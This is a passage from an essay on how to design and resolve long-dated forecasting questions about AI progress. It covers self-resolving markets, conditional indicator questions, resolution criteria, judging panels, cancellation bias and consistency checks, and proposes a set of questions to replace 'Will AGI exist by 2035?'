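Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams answer that share prices respond to companies' earnings even though the stock market has no final ruling either. The comparison is limited because companies can pay dividends and buyers can take them over, while a contract that pays its own closing price has no other source of value.

A better answer is to give the question some chance of resolving on the real outcome. Marinovic, Sørensen and Ottaviani (2011), in *Modeling Idea Markets*, study markets in which a company's employees trade on new ideas and the company observes an idea's true value only some of the time. They call the probability of observing it the "prediction market intensity". Traders then care about both the value and what other traders think of it.

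The arrival-year example, with its public report of 2032 and true answer of 2028, shows how much a small chance can do. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is her squared distance from the truth with probability λ, and otherwise her squared distance from the average forecast. If private evidence is *m* times as precise as the report, everyone ends up giving her own evidence a weight of

λ*m* / (1 + λ*m*)

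and the report the rest. The average forecast is then:

| Chance of real resolution | Private evidence as precise as the report | Private evidence three times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2030 | 2029 |
| 50% | 2030.67 | 2029.60 |
| 10% | 2031.64 | 2031.08 |
| 1% | 2031.96 | 2031.88 |
| 0% | Any year | Any year |

With no chance of real resolution, the forecasters can settle on any year, including 2100. Even a 1 percent chance rules this out, because each would gain by moving a little toward her own estimate. The objection about bubbles therefore applies only to a market that cannot resolve. However, when the chance is small, forecasts depend more on the public report than on the truth. Even at 10 percent, they are much closer to the report than they would be if resolution were certain.

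The same calculation shows a weakness in the theory of reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues also assume that forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about matching the others, and they conclude that each forecaster reports her own evidence. But they assume that forecasters start with no shared information. Once there is a public report, a bigger prize for matching encourages more research but also pulls forecasts toward the report.

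Forecasters have no reason to lean toward the report if they are paid only when the truth comes out. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper even if there is only a fixed chance of applying it. With a 10 percent chance of a check and no payment otherwise, the average in the left column would be 2030, the same as with certain resolution. Prizes would have to be ten times as large to keep the incentive as strong, and the chance of a check must not depend on the answer. The method suits questions that are expensive to check, such as which of ten studies would replicate when there is money to repeat only one. It doesn't help someone who wants to be paid before 2035 for a forecast about 2035.

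### Who decides what counts as right

The day trader who plans to resell in three months and a forecaster in a self-resolving market both earn money by predicting a number that other people will produce later. The trader's buyer may be another day trader who knows no more than she does, whereas a well-chosen reference forecaster has independent evidence and no reason to guess what the next person will say. For a question about where a site's own median will be next year, the reference forecasters are whoever happens to take part, and most of them have already seen the current median.

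To choose good reference forecasters, an organizer has to know who forecasts well. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams discuss an earlier proposal to settle long-term markets by the result of a separate market open only to experts. They object that people often set up a market because they don't know who the experts are. This is a practical problem for AI questions, since superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders have given different answers. If an organizer uses one of these groups as the reference, its biases affect how the question settles, and everyone else can earn money by learning them.

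The organizer can at least keep the two kinds of score separate. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting system that would use peer prediction and interim indicators to score claims about dates as late as 2050. It would label those scores provisional and not treat them as equivalent to scores based on the facts.

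## How can long-dated AI questions be designed to reward being right about the world?

Peer-settled questions let forecasters be scored before anyone knows the answer. Another way to score them early is to ask about an earlier event. If an event in 2027 would be good evidence about what AI will do by 2035, people can forecast that event, get their scores in 2028, and revise their 2035 forecasts.

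### Replacing one distant question with nearer ones

The simplest version is a deadline ladder, which asks the same question with earlier dates. It rewards forecasters sooner, but the early answers reveal little. A forecaster who expects AI to do X in 2034 and one who expects it in 2060 will both correctly predict No for 2027. A better choice is an indicator, a different event that should happen before X if AI is on course to do X.

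A conditional question links the two by asking how likely the distant event is if the indicator happens. Suppose a forecaster gives "AI does X by 2035" a 40 percent chance. The indicator is that AI can reliably complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027, and she gives that 30 percent. If it happens, she would raise her 2035 forecast to 68 percent. These three numbers also fix what she should believe if it doesn't happen, which we can call *n*:

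0.30 × 0.68 + 0.70 × *n* = 0.40, so *n* = 0.28.

Her forecast should therefore rise 28 points after a Yes and fall 12 points after a No, so she contradicts herself if she says a No wouldn't change her mind.

The same numbers also give a measure of how useful the indicator is. Her uncertainty about 2035, measured as *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.24 today and will average 0.206 after the indicator resolves, a reduction of 14 percent. An indicator that would move her forecast more can be much less useful if it is unlikely to happen. One that would raise her forecast to 95 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening reduces her uncertainty by about 1 percent on average.

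*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for good indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, usually asking for warning signs at three successive dates. Question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters quickly judged each one, then spent longer on a shortlist. For every question, they estimated the chance of a Yes and how a Yes would change their forecast of extinction.

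For comparison, the superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. Among those with later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not significant. The most informative interview question was about AI causing over a million deaths and the world failing to respond effectively. It removed 6.3 percent of the uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28 percent for the best popular question. A popular question about language models playing chess removed almost none.

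This evidence is promising but limited. Platform users had not chosen the popular questions for what they revealed about extinction. The eight superforecasters all thought extinction very unlikely, and in some cases one forecaster's strong opinion pushed up the average. The forecasters were also predicting how they would change their minds, which people may do badly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions start to resolve in 2030.

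An indicator that persuades one group may also mean little to another. Eleven experts worried about AI rated a different mix of questions. For them, learning whether anyone had built AGI that met certain safety criteria by 2070 would remove 14.7 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 0.4 percent for the superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly found that the worried group's best indicators concerned whether researchers could make AI safe, while the skeptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrated harm. A useful set of questions needs indicators that both groups accept before the results are known.

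The interviews take a lot of work, and one attempt at a shortcut failed. Colleagues who knew the experts' views well tried to pick the questions the experts would find most informative, but on the 2030 questions their rankings ran roughly opposite to the experts' own.

Indicators also don't remove the wait entirely. Metaculus hosts four of the institute's indicators, along with the extinction question and the conditional questions that link them, in a series that ends in 2100. In the 2035 example, a forecaster's 30 percent gets a score in 2028, but nobody can score her 68 percent until 2035. A site could reward her for moving to 68 percent after a Yes, but that would only show that she had updated as she said she would.

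Some evidence suggests that breaking questions into parts improves forecasts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found that an AI forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it worked through subquestions. However, the method also involved more research, and the questions resolved within about three months.

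### When an indicator stops being evidence

An indicator is useful only while it happens more often in futures where AI goes on to do X. That can change if companies start aiming at it. Suppose developers train specifically for the month-long software tests, and as a result the indicator comes true in half the futures where it would otherwise have failed. Its probability rises from 30 to 65 percent. A Yes should then raise the 2035 forecast only to

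(0.204 + 0.098) / 0.65 = 0.46,

where 0.204 is the chance of X following a genuine success and 0.098 the chance of X following a success that came from the special training. Anyone who still moves to 68 percent is now 22 points too high. A No remains as informative as before.

The organizer can reduce this risk by using several indicators that no single training effort would satisfy, keeping some test items secret, and asking the conditional question again shortly before the indicator resolves. If the forecast has fallen from 68 percent to 46 percent by then, forecasters have noticed the problem.

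### Writing criteria that will still work in 2035

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to define their terms, name an authoritative source, consider borderline cases and say what happens if the source disappears. They recommend Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which is whether someone who could see the future could answer the question definitively. One of their examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several specific ones.

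Using several thresholds also separates opinions that one vague question mixes together. The earlier example, with a strict and a loose reading, would have two contracts, at 20 and 90 cents, instead of one at 55. The drawback is that the same forecasters have to divide their time and money between them.

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* says question writers should decide whether people are forecasting what a source will publish or the truth it is supposed to report, a distinction that matters for benchmarks. Metaculus assumes people are forecasting the truth unless the writer specifies otherwise. The checklist also advises against questions that depend on someone using particular words, because public figures under pressure tend to choose vague ones, much as OpenAI's president did when reporters asked him about AGI.

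A benchmark needs a rule for its own retirement. FrontierMath scores have already reached 94 percent, so a 2035 question about it would have almost nothing left to measure. *Guidelines*, written for an online dictionary of resolution conditions, recommends giving changed conditions version numbers, as programmers do with software. That tells forecasters which test they are predicting, but the author still has to settle three cases in advance:

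- If the publisher replaces the benchmark, the original version still counts. A successor counts only if the publisher has tested the same models on both and stated which scores are equivalent.
- If the publisher stops running it, a named laboratory runs a stored copy before the deadline, using money set aside when the question opened.
- If models reach the threshold early, the question resolves Yes immediately. The site opens a harder question instead of raising the threshold on the old one.

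The threshold must also be reachable. If 6 percent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a question that requires a score of 95 percent may never resolve Yes, however good the models become.

### Does careful drafting prevent disputes?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that randomly assigns different wording to similar questions. The best substitute is Mahrous's comparison of disputed and undisputed Polymarket contracts. Contracts with a clause about borderline cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Contract writers probably add such clauses when they expect trouble, so this doesn't show that the clauses cause disputes. Among contracts with a clause, those that covered more cases had much lower odds of a dispute.

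The source used to settle a question matters too. Users disputed 0.15 percent of contracts that sports officials settled, 0.66 percent of those that relied only on their own description, and 1.64 percent of those about whether somebody would mention a particular word. These figures don't adjust for topic. Better drafting probably has a limited effect, though, since Wen and colleagues found that the rules alone barely predict disputes.

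Questions can also fail because a site has to cancel them. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after requiring the highest clarity rating from an AI reviewer. An expert checked 100 of these and found that three needed cancelling. From this they estimate a cancellation rate of about 4 percent, compared with 8 percent historically on Metaculus. But the estimate's uncertainty range is 1 to 8 percent, and the two sets of questions differ in subject and length.

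All three failures came from missing data. A US government shutdown stopped one source from collecting it, and the other two questions named sources that didn't publish the required figures. Naming a second source might have helped, but a tighter definition would not have. The risk is greater for questions that run to 2035, because their data have years to disappear rather than three months.

### Judges, fallbacks and cancellation

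People want to know some things about AI that no existing source measures. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" that would judge such questions. Choosing judges late can work, but until then forecasters have to guess how the question will be judged. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide.

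A better arrangement is to name the judges, the standard and the ruling date when the question opens. The judges should vote privately for a flat fee and hold no position in the market. Unlike UMA's voters, they would then lose nothing by disagreeing with the majority. If each of five judges has an independent 80 percent chance of applying the standard correctly, a majority will do so 94 percent of the time. Having several judges helps less if they share a misunderstanding.

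The judges can also rule on the best existing system every year, with no money at stake, and publish their reasons. Forecasters would then learn whether the judges are strict or lenient long before 2035. Traders would still have to predict the final ruling, but inside knowledge of the judges would give them less of an advantage.

Canceling a question when its test doesn't happen may look neutral, but it can badly distort the forecast. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of being able to pass a test. Someone will run the test with 80 percent probability if AI can pass it, but only 20 percent if it can't, because nobody wants to pay for an obvious failure. A forecaster's best answer then depends on the rule:

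| If nobody runs the test | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| The site cancels the question | 80% |
| The question resolves No | 40% |
| The organizer pays for a test | 50% |

Paying to run the test a question depends on is the only way to make the forecast match what people believe about AI. If that is too expensive, a panel can judge from the available evidence, and the question should be cancelled only if the panel also fails. Metaculus' *Question Template* already has space for a secondary source and a log of changes.

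### Asking for forecasts before showing the crowd's

Hiding the community prediction for a few days does little for a question that stays open for years. A site could instead invite a new random group every year, collect their probabilities and reasons privately, and publish the group's median beside the community prediction. If the two differ, seeing the community prediction may be affecting people's answers. The site would have to recruit people willing to do the work, and many of them will have seen a famous forecast elsewhere.

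Forecasters' reasons are worth collecting because they help show which of two conflicting forecasts is wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had AI forecasters answer both original questions and related ones, such as their opposites, then trained a language model to revise all the forecasts together. On questions released between May and July 2026, the revision improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent when the model was given the forecaster's reasoning, and by 2.7 percent when it was not.

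Removing contradictions between the forecasts was not enough to improve the score reliably. A mathematical adjustment that removed them all improved the score by only 2.8 percent, and an untrained language model that also removed them all made it 4 percent worse. Averaging ten forecasts of the original question improved the score by 6.6 percent, so some of the gain from related questions may come from forecasting several times. Whether reasons help people as much remains to be tested.

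### Scoring consistency now

Contradictions between a forecaster's predictions are visible immediately, even when the answers are years away. If someone gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2035, at least one number is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores such contradictions by how much a trader could be certain to win by betting against the forecaster. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election and will bet at those odds, a trader can sell her two contracts, each paying $1 if its party wins, for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay out at most $1.

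Researchers tested a range of language models on ten rules that consistent forecasts should follow. One rule is that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Violations of the rule that the chances of Yes and No must add up to 100 percent were a much worse guide to Brier scores, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions.

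A high correlation between consistency and accuracy doesn't make consistency a good target, since better models tend to be better at both. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, it became more consistent on the rules they targeted, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes several of the consistency checks, so if a site paid for consistency, people could earn money without learning anything about AI.

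Consistency checks work better as a warning to forecasters than as a basis for prizes. In the conditional trees study, the survey checked whether each participant's probabilities were consistent with one another and prompted them to revise any that weren't. A forecasting site could do the same for AI questions and award prizes only for forecasts it can compare with outcomes. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which could be used to test whether consistency today predicts accuracy over several years.

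### Rewriting "Will AGI exist by 2035?"

*Best practices for question writing* uses "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term. The invented questions below replace that term and mostly concern remote work, meaning paid work that a person can do entirely by computer. An organizer would write the full rules before forecasting began.

| Question | Threshold and date | Who settles it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
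| Software projects | AI completes tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, at least 80% of the time, by December 31, 2027 | METR's published measurements | A named second laboratory uses METR's method, then the panel judges |
| Remote work, early trial | AI's work is at least as good as a professional's on 50% of 200 sampled assignments, in a trial during 2030 | Reviewers who don't know who did the work, employed by a named research group | The panel uses any completed sample of at least 50 assignments |
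| Remote work, late trial | The same, but on 90% of assignments, in a trial during 2035 | The same group | The same |
| Economic effect | US output per hour grows at least 5% in any calendar year from 2028 to 2035 | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first full-year estimate | The panel applies the same formula to other official data |
| General ability | One AI system can do nearly all remote jobs as well as a competent professional, given a new employee's instructions, on December 31, 2035 | A majority of nine named judges, by March 31, 2036 | Replacements come from a published list. If fewer than five vote, the late trial decides. The site cancels only if that is missing too |

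The first question is the 2027 indicator from the earlier example, and a conditional question would connect it to the last question. Forecasters would get scores in 2028, 2031 and 2036, and the economic question might resolve between those years. The organizer could ask about both trial thresholds in both years, and could then also check that no forecaster gives the 90 percent threshold a higher probability than the 50 percent threshold.

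The trials are the main expense. If each assignment costs $1,000 for the professional and $300 for the reviewers, a round of 200 costs $260,000. That is a lot for a forecasting site. Metaculus also normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so somebody else has to do the work. Staff would then need only minutes to read the published trial result or ruling.

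The set of questions doesn't stop anyone from betting on how prices will move. The day trader can still buy the longest-dated contract before a product launch and sell it afterwards. Interest on positions would help patient traders bet against her, and they would get some of their money back sooner, when the earlier questions resolve. The engineer gains most, because she can show by 2028 whether she understands AI progress.

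The set of questions leaves out several things people mean by AGI. It doesn't test physical work, which the Metaculus question covered with its model car. It would miss a powerful system that a company keeps secret, unless the company lets the testers or judges examine it. Short assignments may not show whether AI can run a business for five years or make original discoveries, and no question covers whether AI would obey its owners. The results could also conflict if AI passed both trials while productivity barely grew. A newspaper that wanted one probability of AGI would have to choose among the questions.

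### The case for keeping the question broad

Critics of this approach argue that making the criteria precise changes the question to one nobody asked. Metaculus recommends replacing "When will the United States collapse?" with a question about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The score is easy to look up, but a country can become much less free without collapsing, so someone worried about collapse would learn little from the forecast.

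*Systematizing Epistemics* compares the choice between detailed rules and general principles to accounting, where American standards rely more on detailed rules written beforehand and international standards rely more on principles applied as cases arise. It argues that forecasters often default to detailed rules without considering the alternative. A question's author could instead explain what the question is meant to capture and leave some details to be judged later.

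A commenter on *Systematizing Epistemics* replied that the harm from uncertainty about the ruling probably outweighs the benefit of a more faithful one. The earlier disputes over Zelenskyy's suit and AGI on Manifold support this worry. But precise rules can also lead to unexpected rulings. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points out that a technicality sometimes makes a Metaculus question resolve against the answer most people consider obvious. The commenter also thinks many authors wouldn't bother to write questions if every site demanded that much precision.

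The disagreement depends on two error rates. Suppose a precise question has the same answer as the one readers care about 75 percent of the time, and nobody ever misjudges it. A broad question matches what they care about 95 percent of the time, but judges get it wrong 15 percent of the time. The broad question's ruling will be right for readers' purposes in

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815,

or about 82 percent of cases, so it does better. If judges are wrong 30 percent of the time, this falls to 68 percent and the precise question wins. For AI questions nobody has measured either rate, and dispute counts capture neither.

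The conditional trees study suggests that the two approaches can work together. The question the superforecasters rated most informative combined a count of deaths with a panel's opinion of the world's response. The top 2030 question for both groups asked whether AI systems would deprive many people of access to their money, the vote or other necessities. It used exact thresholds, such as at least 1 percent of a country's population having their assets frozen for over a year. But a list of such thresholds is hard to read, and on Polymarket, questions with harder-to-read rules tend to have more disputes.

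An organizer could estimate the first error rate with little extra work. Whenever a precise AI question resolves, the panel could also judge whether the event happened in the ordinary sense of the question's title, as Cotra did when she decided that AI had beaten her mathematics forecast "in spirit". After 50 such questions, the organizer would know roughly how often precise criteria give an answer that readers would reject. To estimate the second error rate, the organizer could give the same cases to two separate panels and count how often they disagree.
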